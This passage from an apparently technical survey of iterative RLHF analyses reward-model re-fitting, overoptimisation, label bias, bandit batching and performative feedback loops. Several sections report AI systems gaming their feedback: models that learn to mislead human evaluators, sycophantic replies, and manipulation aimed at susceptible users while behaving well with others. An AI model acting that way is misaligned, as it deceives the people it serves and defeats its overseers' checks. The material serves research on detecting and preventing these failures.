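for each point of proxy score. With noise a quarter as variable as the true value, 80% of any proxy gain is real. Such noise wastes effort but never makes the gold score fall, which is why they attribute most of the downturn to β, the error that appears when outputs leave the region the proxy was trained on.

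The conclusion holds in the formula because the formula keeps α fixed. Whether it holds in practice depends on where the noise comes from. If the noise comes from having too few labels, pooling labels across rounds should reduce it and improve α. The experiments that varied the number of labels don't settle this, because α and β changed less regularly than they did with proxy size. Much of the noise that comes from the labellers' own judgements may remain even after collecting more of the same judgements.

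### Weekly rounds at Anthropic and Meta

Developers were already running rounds when the formula appeared. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic updated its reward models and policies roughly every week for about five weeks. Each week, crowdworkers chatted with the latest models and chose between pairs of replies. The team mixed those comparisons with the earlier ones, trained new reward models on them, and used those reward models to train new policies.

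The same work introduced d. During much of training, the reward model's score rose linearly with the square root of the KL divergence. Bai and colleagues explain this with a series expansion. When the policy changes slightly, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, because it is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed. The reward grows in proportion to the change, because the original policy has not yet been optimised for that reward, so the gain in reward is proportional to √KL. A team can use this relation to estimate how far a policy must move to reach a given proxy score. Doubling the gain takes about four times the divergence. But the relation describes only the proxy. When crowdworkers compared snapshots of the weekly models, their preferences did not match the gains that the reward models predicted.

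To test whether the new data helped, the researchers compared two 52-billion-parameter models trained with identical settings and equal amounts of data. One reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons of replies from early models. The other learned from about 15,000 of those comparisons, 15,000 from models that used best-of-n sampling, and 15,000 from the weekly RLHF models. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

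This is stronger evidence than a simulation in one respect, because real people supplied both the labels and the verdicts. Like the four-round simulation by Wolf and colleagues, it indicates that labels on newer outputs are more useful than the same number of labels on early ones. It doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly rounds, because a third of the mixture came from best-of-n sampling. It also tests the choice of data rather than comparing a loop with a single long optimisation.

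The weekly data also gave an early sign of diminishing returns. The final reward model correctly predicted people's choices 74% of the time on replies from the early models, 70% on best-of-n replies and 67% on replies from the weekly models. Good replies are harder to tell apart, so each label in later rounds provides less information.

Meta also collected labels in weekly batches for its Llama 2 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the team trained five successive RLHF versions. Up to the fourth, it used only a form of best-of-n. It sampled several answers per prompt from the latest model, kept the one the reward model scored highest, and trained on those answers. The third version learned only from the second version's answers and got worse at some things, such as writing rhyming poems. From then on, the team also trained on the best answers from all earlier versions, which it says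 fixed the problem.

The Llama 2 team also checked for overoptimisation by scoring its models with a second reward model, trained on more varied public data. The two scores did not diverge, and the team suggested that the repeated updates might be the reason. This is a guess, because the team had no version trained without repeated updates for comparison. Two reward models can also share errors, so their agreement does not rule out overoptimisation. For Llama 3, Meta ran six rounds and collected new preference labels in each (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024).

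### How often developers re-fit in 2025 and 2026

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says that production RLHF is rarely a single pass and that developers keep updating preference data and reward models, but it doesn't say how often. Individual reports range from never re-fitting to re-fitting after every 64 labels.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for turning a base model into an assistant, is at one end of the range. It optimised against a ready-made public reward model, with a penalty on length. It took only the prompts from Anthropic's 2022 data and collected no new labels, so the reward model never learned from the policy's own outputs.

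Meta's social chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger went through 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) write in *CharacterFlywheel* that each step must be large enough to make progress but small enough to avoid overfitting. They measure a step by how often the reward model prefers the new version's replies to the old version's, and they learned roughly where the limit lay from the failure of version 12. Successful versions won 50% to 65% of these comparisons on conversations from real users. Version 12 won 70.7% on those conversations, but only 43.7% on conversations from internal testers. In a live trial, it left the breadth of user engagement almost unchanged (+0.05%) and reduced its depth by 2.9%. The version before it had raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%.

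The team now keeps the win rate below 65% and aims for 60%. Under a Bradley–Terry model with the same score gap in every pair, those rates correspond to proxy gains of about 0.6 and 0.4 points per round, compared with 0.9 for version 12. This is a trust region measured in proxy score instead of KL. Gao and colleagues offer some support for using proxy score. They found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning use very different amounts of KL but look much more alike when compared by proxy score. The evidence for the particular threshold is weaker, since the team set it after one failure and had only three later versions to try it on.

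In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a simulation to compare re-fitting frequencies. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, with a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro replacing human judges. Their periodic version re-fits after every 400 batches of 64 choices, so 200,000 labels make about eight rounds. Each round trains a reward model on all the labels so far and restarts the policy from the original. They report that shorter periods increase the advantage over a single round but require more training of new models.

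Their main algorithm avoids that drawback by adjusting the reward model and the policy a little after every batch of 64 choices. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched a single round that used 200,000. The algorithm also estimates the reward model's uncertainty and picks informative pairs of replies to label, so frequent re-fitting accounts for only part of the gain. Their figure of a 1,000-fold gain in label efficiency at a million labels is an extrapolation.

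Frequent re-fitting alone did not prevent collapse. Asghari and colleagues found that earlier algorithms of this kind improve for a while and then abruptly lose performance. They prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every reinforcement signal, without changing the reward model. The cause may therefore have been unstable policy training rather than exploitation of the proxy, and re-fitting can't fix that instability.

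Re-fitting too often can also hurt. When Ackermann and colleagues varied the amount of policy training between re-fits, longer intervals reached a higher gold score, including at the same KL divergence. Re-fitting every 10,000 samples did significantly worse than the longer intervals, although short intervals looked better early in training. PPO relies on a second network that predicts rewards, and the researchers suspect that this network needs about 20,000 samples to adapt to each new reward model. Their re-fits also added no new labels, unlike those in the DeepMind simulation, so frequent re-fitting had this drawback and less benefit to offset it. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) uses two policy updates for every reward-model update in each round.

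| Work | Reward model re-fitted | Policy at the start of each round |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | About weekly for five weeks | New model trained each time |
| *Llama 2* | As weekly label batches arrived | Base model |
| Nie and colleagues | About monthly | Llama 3.1 base for the series |
| Asghari and colleagues, periodic | Every 25,600 choices | Original policy |
| Asghari and colleagues, main algorithm | Every 64 choices | Latest policy |
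| *Rufus-Air* | Never | Single round |

Most of the loops restart the policy, so progress carries over mainly through the data. At Meta, part of that data is selected replies from recent models, which the next version learns to imitate before reinforcement learning begins. A restarted policy can therefore already differ from the original when its next reinforcement-learning phase starts. The k-round formula doesn't cover this case or a plain restart.

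### How few rounds can be enough

Statisticians have studied a simpler version of the problem, called the batched multi-armed bandit. A learner chooses T times among K options with unknown average rewards and sees results only at the end of each batch of choices, much as a team sees labels only at the end of a round. Clinical trials run in stages have the same structure. The learner's regret is the total reward it loses by not always choosing the best option.

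A learner needs surprisingly few batches. Suppose it has tried each remaining option about t times. It can then rule out any option that is worse than the best by much more than 1/√t, so each further choice adds at most about 1/√t of regret. If the next batch runs until t′ choices have been made, it adds at most about t′/√t. The best possible worst-case regret over T choices is about √T, even with instant feedback. Keeping each batch's regret near that level allows t′ = √(T·t), so early batches should be short and later ones long. With a million choices, the batches can end after about 1,000, 32,000, 178,000, 422,000 and 649,000 choices, and a final batch can run to the end. The number of batches grows very slowly, like log log T.

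*Batched bandit problems* (2015) gives this rate for two options, and *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) extends it to K options, with a matching lower bound that holds even if the learner chooses batch sizes as it goes. A stricter standard is the lowest regret on each particular problem, where some options may be clearly worse than others. Meeting it takes about log T batches. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) gives an algorithm whose regret with B batches has an extra factor of T^(1/B) compared with instant feedback. When T is a million choices, the factor is 1,000 for two batches, 32 for four, 10 for six and 2.7 for fourteen. Removing it takes at least on the order of log T/log log T batches.

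Reward models generalise from one output to another, which a bandit model with separate options does not allow. *Optimal Batched Linear Bandits* (2024) studies a closer case, where rewards depend linearly on shared features and about log log T batches are again enough. For problems with many steps, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, define deployment complexity as the number of times a learner must deploy a new policy, collecting a large batch of data each time, before it finds a nearly optimal one. They prove lower bounds and give algorithms that match them when the environment has a known linear structure.

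These results suggest that four to six rounds are not obviously too few for learning what people prefer. But they apply to a learner that can try any option in any batch, which a trust region forbids. With a cap of 0.02 nats per round and every step in the same direction, reaching 7.4 nats takes 20 rounds and reaching 118 nats takes 77. At one round a week, 77 rounds would take almost a year and a half. Most of those rounds would be needed only to keep the policy near its latest labels, which has no value in the bandit theory.

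The theory also assumes unbiased feedback, so that errors in individual results average out. If labellers consistently overrate an option by more than the gap between it and the best option, the learner will settle on it with growing confidence. The regret then grows in proportion to T, no matter how many batches the learner uses.

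## Label errors that survive every re-fit

Re-fitting makes the proxy accurate near the current policy only if the labels are accurate there. Part of the proxy's error changes from round to round because each batch of labels is a new sample. Another part stays the same because the people or programs that supply the labels repeat the same mistakes. Small updates from a moving anchor cancel much of the sampling error, but they don't cancel the error from these repeated mistakes.

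### Averaging errors over rounds

With a penalty of λ per nat and a moving anchor, each round multiplies the policy by exp(r/λ), where r is the proxy score. If the team re-fits the proxy, r differs between rounds. Write the proxy of round k as r_k = v + e_k, the true value plus that round's error. After K rounds,

$$\pi_K\ \propto\ \pi_0\exp\Big(\frac1\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}r_k\Big)=\pi_0\exp\Big(\frac K\lambda\,(v+\bar e)\Big),\qquad \bar e=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}e_k.$$

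A single optimisation against the average of all K proxies, with penalty λ/K, would give the same policy. Because this policy maximises that penalised average, its true score falls short of any other policy π* by at most

$$2\max_y|\bar e(y)|+\frac{\lambda}{K}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The last term fades as rounds accumulate. What remains depends on the average error, in which overestimates and underestimates offset each other.

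Vieillard, Scherrer and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage the Average*, proved the corresponding result for policies that act many times in a row. In each round j their algorithm re-estimates the value q of every action in every state, with error ε_j, and then updates the policy under a KL penalty measured from the latest one. The shortfall from the best possible values q* satisfies

$$\|q_*-q_{\pi_k}\|\ \le\ \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big\|\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\varepsilon_j\Big\|+\frac{4}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{v_{\max}}{k}.$$

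The double bars stand for the largest absolute value over all states and actions, and v_max is the largest possible return plus a term that grows with λ. Without the KL penalty, the usual bound contains a weighted average of the sizes ‖ε_j‖, so errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. Its multiplier is also larger, at 2γ/(1 − γ)² instead of 2/(1 − γ), which for γ = 0.99 is 19,800 instead of 200. The penalised method converges more slowly in the long run, because its last term shrinks like 1/k, while the matching term without the penalty shrinks like γᵏ. At γ = 0.99, however, 1/k is the smaller of the two from the second round to about the 640th.

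Suppose the error on one output is independent across rounds, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average of 25 such errors has a standard deviation of 1/√25 = 0.2, although the average absolute value of the individual errors stays near 0.8 if they are normally distributed. If the labels also overrate the output by 0.5 in every round, that part of the average error stays at 0.5 no matter how many rounds are averaged.

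A shared bias does harm only if it differs between outputs. *StaQ* (Davey, Shilova and colleagues, 2025) proves that adding the same constant to every error leaves its policy-improvement guarantee unchanged, so labellers who score everything half a point too high cause no trouble. Labellers who overrate one kind of reply do cause trouble. Suppose a plain answer is truly worth 0.3 points more than a flattering one, but labellers overrate flattery by 0.5. The proxy then favours flattery by 0.2 on average. Suppose also that the difference between the two proxy scores contains fresh noise each round, with a standard deviation of 1.

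| Rounds | Chance that training has favoured flattery, unbiased labels | The same, labels biased by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 58% |
| 25 | 7% | 84% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 98% |

Averaging rescues the team with unbiased labels. For the other team, it removes the noise that might by luck have hidden the bias.

### Whether the errors really cancel

Vieillard and colleagues assume that each round's error averages to zero regardless of what happened in earlier rounds. They also assume that the policy update is exact, which they say does not hold for neural networks.

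*Geometric Value Iteration* (Kitamura, Zhu and Matsubara, 2021) gives an example in which errors don't cancel across rounds. The error is zero except in every hundredth round, when it is a random number between 0 and 100. In small random mazes, the policy never settled under a light KL penalty. A heavy penalty reached the best policy, but learning was much slower. The paper proposes raising the penalty in rounds with large errors, so that those rounds count less. If 24 rounds have errors of about 1 and one has an error of 25, the large error adds 1 to a plain average, but only about 0.04 if each error is weighted by the inverse of its size.

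Bad rounds are hard to identify. The practical algorithm estimates the error from how far the network's predictions lie from its training targets. A bias in the labels would already be in the targets, so this estimate would miss it.

Errors can also carry over from one round to the next. If each round's error keeps 90% of the previous one, bringing the noise down to a given level takes about 19 times as many rounds as it would if errors were independent. Davey and colleagues give two reasons to expect carryover in deep reinforcement learning. Developers usually continue training the previous round's network, and successive rounds share data. Pooling labels, which worked best for Wolf and colleagues, also shares data between rounds, but the larger pool makes each round's error smaller.

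Davey and colleagues tested whether errors still cancel when networks are re-used. They chose small control tasks, including a pendulum, for which software can compute the exact values. In every round they trained a network for 5,000 gradient steps and measured its error. They compared the largest error in a weighted average of recent estimates with the largest error in the latest estimate. Across 50 random seeds, the weighted average's largest error fell below the latest estimate's as training went on, so some cancellation happens even with re-used networks.

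They also trained on five simplified Atari games, with 20 seeds each, using policies that act on a weighted average of the last M value networks. With M = 1, equivalent to no KL penalty, training could be unstable and collapse. Performance improved with M, and at M = 300 it was virtually indistinguishable from keeping every network. The rewards were always correct, so the averaging cancelled estimation errors.

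Pulling the policy back towards its starting point limits how much the errors cancel. Vieillard and colleagues show this for an entropy bonus, which draws the policy towards uniform choice. Recent errors then count for more than old ones, and the average error no longer goes to zero. If each round keeps 90% of the accumulated scores, the average of independent errors with standard deviation 1 settles at a standard deviation of √(0.1/1.9) ≈ 0.23. The mixing step described earlier, which returns each policy part of the way to the original, has the same effect. It caps both the cumulative shift and the number of rounds over which errors can average out.

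### When no reward model in the class is right

If the reward model is too simple to represent the true reward, error remains even with unlimited, unbiased labels. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a learner's total loss can grow only logarithmically with the amount of data, but it assumes that the true value function is one the learner can fit.

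Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, drop that assumption. In the simpler of their two settings, prompts arrive one at a time. The policy answers, and the learner sees the reply's true reward, between 0 and 1, plus noise that averages zero. It re-fits the reward model to all the data so far, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and reweights a fixed reference policy by exp(ηR), where R is the resulting score and η corresponds to 1/λ. The regret, measured here against the best policy under the same KL penalty, is after T prompts at most of order

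$$\eta\,\big[\,d\,\log(NT/\delta)+T\zeta^2\,\big].$$

N is the number of reward models in the class, and d measures how much data the learner needs before it can predict the rest. ζ is the best model's largest error over all prompts and replies. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ. The first term grows very slowly with T, while the second grows by the same amount with every prompt.

If we ignore the constants the bound omits, then with N = 1,000, d = 10, δ = 0.05 and ζ = 0.1 the two terms are equal at about 20,000 prompts. At a million prompts, the logarithmic term is 237 and the misspecification term is 10,000.

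That loss is only ηζ² per reply, or 0.01 at η = 1. It stays small because the reference is fixed and the penalty never weakens. A moving anchor raises the effective η every round, so the loss per reply can rise towards 2ζ = 0.2, the largest loss that errors of up to 0.1 in either direction can cause.

The guarantee holds only if the designer knows ζ or searches over candidate values, and the noise does not produce extreme outliers. Hong and colleagues note that a KL penalty alone can fail when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not very rare.

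Fresh labels or importance-weighted re-fitting can shift a limited reward model's mistakes onto outputs that the policy no longer produces. Neither works for mistakes in the labels themselves, because the theory treats the average label as the true reward. If evaluators rate a bad output highly, a perfect reward model will too.

### Evaluators who approve the same mistakes

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse training with a faulty checker that marks each reply right or wrong. Let TPR be the share of correct replies it approves, FPR the share of wrong replies it approves, and J = TPR − FPR. Under an idealised version of GRPO, the share p of wrong replies changes at the rate

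$$\dot p=-c\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where c is the learning rate and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the checker's verdicts. Only J can change the sign. A checker that approves 90% of correct programs and 40% of wrong ones has J = 0.5, so wrong answers still die out, just more slowly. If J is negative, they take over.

To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Python tasks and artificially corrupted the verdicts. Held-out accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

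This would be reassuring if evaluators were equally likely to approve every wrong answer, but they may not be. Suppose they approve 90% of correct answers, 10% of ordinary wrong answers and 95% of a rare kind of wrong answer that looks convincing. At the start, 60% of answers are correct, 39.6% are ordinary mistakes and 0.4% are convincing mistakes, so J is high, at 0.79. Suppose also that every re-fit is perfect, so the proxy equals the approval rate, and that λ is 0.1.

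| After round | Correct answers | Answers approved | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 58% | 11% |
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 93% |
| 5 | 92% | 90% | 95% |
| 10 | 50% | 92% | 95% |
| 15 | 8% | 95% | 95% |

The first round is very successful, but after that, training can raise approval only by replacing correct answers with convincing mistakes. The odds of a convincing mistake grow by a factor of e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 per round, and J is negative by the fifth round, although no evaluator has changed. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that these rates may drift as the policy changes, in which case their equation gives only the direction at each moment. More rounds, smaller steps and larger batches of labels from the same evaluators would change only the timing of the outcome here.

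### What happens when people judge the optimised outputs

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that ordinary RLHF made models better at convincing human evaluators but no better at the tasks, although nobody had trained the models to mislead. Evaluators had three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct, and the researchers compared their verdicts with known correct answers. After RLHF, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 points on programming problems. The experiment covered a single round of optimisation, but a team that re-fitted its proxy on those verdicts would have built the extra errors into the new proxy.

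Ordinary users can favour replies that do them no good. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in all, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Participants rated agreeable replies higher in quality and trusted the model that gave them more. The same replies left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the conflict. Thumbs-up ratings collected after such conversations would reward the wrong reply, and collecting more of them would not correct the error.

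In each round of an earlier simulation, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) collected feedback on the latest model from users played by language models, then trained the model to win their approval. The model reliably learned harmful ways of doing so. When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, it learned to treat those users differently and behaved well with the rest, so an average over all users would hardly have shown the problem. Real users may be easier or harder to win over than simulated ones, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often this would happen in a product.

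OpenAI's update of GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 is the best-known case in a deployed product. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. The resulting model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

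The checks before release mostly shared the bias. Offline evaluations looked good, and a small group of trial users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that measured sycophancy, and it released the update because the trial users had responded well. It began to withdraw the update three days later. This account is OpenAI's own early assessment and doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. Still, user approval was both part of the reward and evidence that the reward was working, so agreement between the two could not reveal a fault in approval itself.

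### Changing the source of the labels

If more labels of the same kind don't help, a team has to change what the labels measure, for example by giving evaluators more help. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024), two models argued for opposing answers to questions about a text that the judge could not read. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate, and weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. The experiment measured the judges' accuracy but did not train a policy on their verdicts over many rounds. Average accuracy is also the wrong measure for the loop. In the example above, the evaluators at first approve only 11% of wrong answers. For debate to help, they would have to approve convincing mistakes less often than correct answers, and those mistakes are at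 first too rare to affect an average.

Another way is to ask for feedback later. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues trained assistants that advise people on purchases, restaurants and courses. When evaluators gave feedback straight after the conversation, they rewarded advice that sounded good, and training on that feedback raised users' satisfaction while reducing the real benefit to them. When evaluators first saw a simulation of the advice's consequences, training on their feedback served users substantially better, including in tests with people. Simulated consequences can be wrong too, but the evaluator no longer has to rely on the assistant's claims.

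Checks against the truth need not cover every label. Suppose the team replaces a random share a of the verdicts with the correct ones, and evaluators approve convincing mistakes more often than correct answers by a margin g. The proxy stops favouring the mistakes once

$$a>\frac{g}{1+g}.$$

In the example g is 0.05, so checking just under 5% of labels is enough to stop the odds of a convincing mistake from growing. Checking 10% cuts those odds by about 42% per round. If evaluators approved only 70% of correct answers, g would be 0.25 and the team would have to check more than 20%. The calculation assumes that the reward model cannot distinguish the prompts the team can check from the ones it can't. If the team can check only arithmetic, for example, the proxy can learn to reward truth in arithmetic and approval everywhere else.

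Tasks with verifiable outcomes take this furthest, because a program can check every answer. In Ackermann and colleagues' test on school mathematics, adding an exact check to the reward prevented the collapse that a judge model's scores alone had caused. But few checks are that exact. Rad and colleagues note that unit tests cover only some of the cases a program must handle, and that harder problems tend to have fewer tests, with a larger share written by models. They expect test results on the hardest problems to become almost unrelated to whether the program works, and possibly worse than chance.

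## When the policy's outputs shape the next proxy

Repeated re-estimation may not converge even when the labels are accurate. The proxy determines which outputs the policy produces, and those outputs become the training data for the next proxy. If the reward model is too limited to be accurate on all outputs, a re-fit can correct the error that the policy has just exploited but introduce another elsewhere, which the policy exploits next.

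### Models that change their own data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that influence what they predict. A bank that judges an applicant likely to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The researchers describe such effects with a distribution map D(θ), the distribution of data that appears once a model with parameters θ is in use. The map has sensitivity ε if, for any two models,

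$$W\big(\mathcal D(\theta),\mathcal D(\theta')\big)\le\varepsilon\,\|\theta-\theta'\|.$$

W is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If ε is zero, the model does not influence its data.

Repeated risk minimisation retrains the model each round on data that resulted from deploying the previous version. If θ_t is the version in use after t rounds, the next version is the model with the lowest average loss on data drawn from D(θ_t), the distribution that deploying θ_t produces.

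A model is stable if retraining leaves it unchanged, and optimal if no other model has a lower loss when each is evaluated on the data it would bring about.

A biased coin shows the difference between the stable and optimal values of θ. A feature X is +1 or −1, and the model forecasts heads with probability 1/2 + θX. The forecast influences the coin, whose true chance of heads is 1/2 + μX + εθX. The loss is the squared error. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, repeated retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and converges to the stable value μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. When X = 1, the stable model forecasts 75%, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.33. When X = 1, the optimal model forecasts 83% although the true chance is 77%, but its influence makes the coin more predictable and lowers the average squared error from 0.188 to 0.183.

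Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, distinguish two ways of lowering the loss, learning and steering. Learning fits the model to the data as they are, and steering moves the data to where the model does well. Repeated risk minimisation uses only learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, because the data there never contradict the model even if a much better model exists. By the same argument, a policy that has stopped changing in the loop is not necessarily a good one.

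### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem needs two properties of the loss. It must be γ-strongly convex in the parameters, meaning that it curves upwards at least as steeply as a parabola with second derivative γ. It must also be β-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most β for each unit of change in the data or the parameters. (This γ is not the discount factor, and this β is not the coefficient in the overoptimisation curves.) If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a unique stable point θ_S, and

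$$\|\theta_t-\theta_S\|\le\Big(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\Big)^t\,\|\theta_0-\theta_S\|.$$

If two models are a distance Δ apart, the data they bring about differ by at most εΔ, so by smoothness the average gradients of the loss differ by at most βεΔ. When the loss has curvature of at least γ, a change of g in the gradient moves the minimum by at most g/γ. The two retrained models are therefore at most (εβ/γ)Δ apart. If εβ/γ is below 1, each retraining brings any two models closer together, and repeated retraining converges to the same model from any starting point. In the coin example, εβ/γ is 0.2.

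Perdomo and colleagues give a simple case in which retraining never settles. The model is a single number θ between 0 and 1, the prediction is θ itself, and the loss is again the squared error. The outcome is 1 if θ is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Starting from θ = 0, every outcome is 1, so retraining sets θ to 1. Every outcome is then 0, so retraining sets θ back to 0, and the cycle repeats forever. Each new version has the largest possible error on the data that follow its release. No stable point exists. The optimal value is 1/2, with a loss of 1/4, but retraining from there would move θ straight to 0. The map jumps at 1/2, so no finite ε describes it.

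A smooth map is not enough either. With a loss of βyθ, which is linear in θ, and an outcome y = εθ, retraining makes θ alternate between −1 and 1 for any positive ε. When the loss has no curvature, a slight change in the data can move the minimum from one end of the range to the other.

Fitting all past data damps the cycle. If every retraining in the 0/1 example used all the outcomes so far, θ would run 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43, closing in on 1/2. Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove a general version in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*. For any learning algorithm whose average regret shrinks to zero, a uniform random mixture of the models it produces becomes stable, whatever the distribution map. A mixture is stable if no single model would have done better on the data that resulted from deploying the mixture. To apply the guarantee directly, a developer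 would have to serve users randomly chosen past versions. The guarantee also covers only stability, so the mixture can still be far from optimal.

### The RLHF loop as a distribution map

In RLHF, the proxy takes the place of θ, and D is the distribution of labelled outputs from a policy optimised against that proxy. D's sensitivity to the proxy depends on the penalty λ, because the policy reweights its outputs by exp(r/λ). For the chat model that starts with an even split between long and short replies, a small change in the gap between their proxy scores changes the share of long replies by at most 1/(4λ) times as much. This factor is 0.1 at λ = 2.5 and 2,500 at λ = 0.0001, the penalty that Wolf and colleagues used. At their penalty, a score gap of 0.001 points would lead a fully optimised policy to multiply the odds of a long reply by about 22,000.

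Whether a sharp reaction leads to cycles depends on how the next proxy responds. Suppose reply length x, measured from the original average, is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and a reply's true value is −(x − 3)²/2, so the best length is 3. A linear reward model can learn only whether longer or shorter is better and by how much. Fitted to accurate labels on replies with average length m, it learns a slope of 3 − m. Trained on short replies, it correctly learns that longer is better but wrongly extends that rule to any length.

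Optimising against this slope moves the average length by slope/λ from the anchor. A fixed anchor at 0 and a moving anchor therefore give

$$m_{k+1}=\frac{3-m_k}{\lambda}\qquad\text{and}\qquad m_{k+1}=m_k+\frac{3-m_k}{\lambda}.$$

In the last column of the table, a hard limit replaces the penalty. The policy must stay within 0.02 nats of a moving anchor in each round, which lets it move by up to 0.2 per round.

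| Round | Fixed anchor, λ = 2 | Fixed anchor, λ = 0.8 | Moving anchor, λ = 2 | Moving anchor, λ = 0.4 | Step limit of 0.02 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −0.9 | 2.3 | −3.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 13.1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −2.4 | 2.8 | −12.2 | 0.8 |
| Later | settles at 1 | swings grow | settles at 3 | swings grow | stays within 0.2 of 3 |

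With a fixed anchor, 1/λ takes the place of εβ/γ. The loop converges if λ is above 1, and at λ = 1 the average length alternates forever between 0 and 3. When the loop converges, it settles at 3/(1 + λ), well short of the best length, and more rounds do not help. A moving anchor removes that shortfall and works with penalties down to λ = 0.5. With the step limit, the loop takes 15 rounds to reach the best length, but any later swings stay within one step, even with no penalty.

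A step limit controls overshooting, but it does not stop runaway growth when the feedback reinforces itself. Suppose evaluators come to like whatever length they are used to, so that the fitted slope is 0.1 + 0.1m at average length m. Each re-fit then favours longer replies more strongly than the last. Under the step limit, the average length grows by 0.2 per round without end. A fixed anchor with λ = 0.2 also controls overshooting, and it stops the growth at an average length of 1.

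This difference also explains why small steps do not widen the theoretical guarantee. Perdomo and colleagues analyse retraining with a single gradient step per round. As the steps shrink, their condition approaches ε < γ/(β + γ), which is stricter than the condition for full retraining. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report later work that matches the full-retraining threshold of γ/β with well-chosen step sizes but does not exceed it. The theorem has to cover every distribution map with a given sensitivity, including the self-reinforcing ones. It also assumes that a given model always leads to the same data. This assumption fails with a moving anchor, because the outputs depend on the previous policy as well as the latest proxy. Researchers have extended the framework to cover such cases.

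Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining in a simulation built on the credit records of 18,357 people. A simulated bank predicted defaults, and applicants adjusted three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look safer. The easier the features were to adjust, the larger ε was. Full retraining converged within a few rounds for small values of ε and diverged for large ones. Retraining with single gradient steps converged more slowly and also diverged for large ε. None of the values tested with gradient steps met the theoretical condition for convergence, but the runs with small ε converged anyway, so the condition is stricter than necessary.

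For policies that act over many steps, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a 2023 analysis of performative reinforcement learning by Mandal and colleagues, in which the environment's dynamics change with the deployed policy. Repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if the environment is not too sensitive to the policy. This supports the general pattern, but in that analysis the environment reacts to the policy, whereas in RLHF a reward model that learns from labels does.

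How often to deploy also depends on sensitivity. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, updating after every sample works best when the data react weakly to the model. When they react strongly, collecting more data before each deployment converges faster, because each update is then closer to a full retraining.

### A game between the policy and the reward model

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, ask what the policy's training would look like if it took the next re-fit into account. They treat the loop as a Stackelberg game, a two-level game in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy, with parameters θ, is the leader. The reward model, with parameters φ, is the follower, and it minimises its prediction loss L on the policy's outputs:

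$$\max_\theta\ F(\theta)=J\big(\theta,\varphi^*(\theta)\big),\qquad \varphi^*(\theta)=\arg\min_\varphi L(\theta,\varphi).$$

J is the average proxy score minus the usual KL penalty. The policy's parameters enter F twice, so the chain rule gives two terms:

$$\frac{dF}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial J}{\partial\varphi}\,\frac{d\varphi^*}{d\theta}.$$

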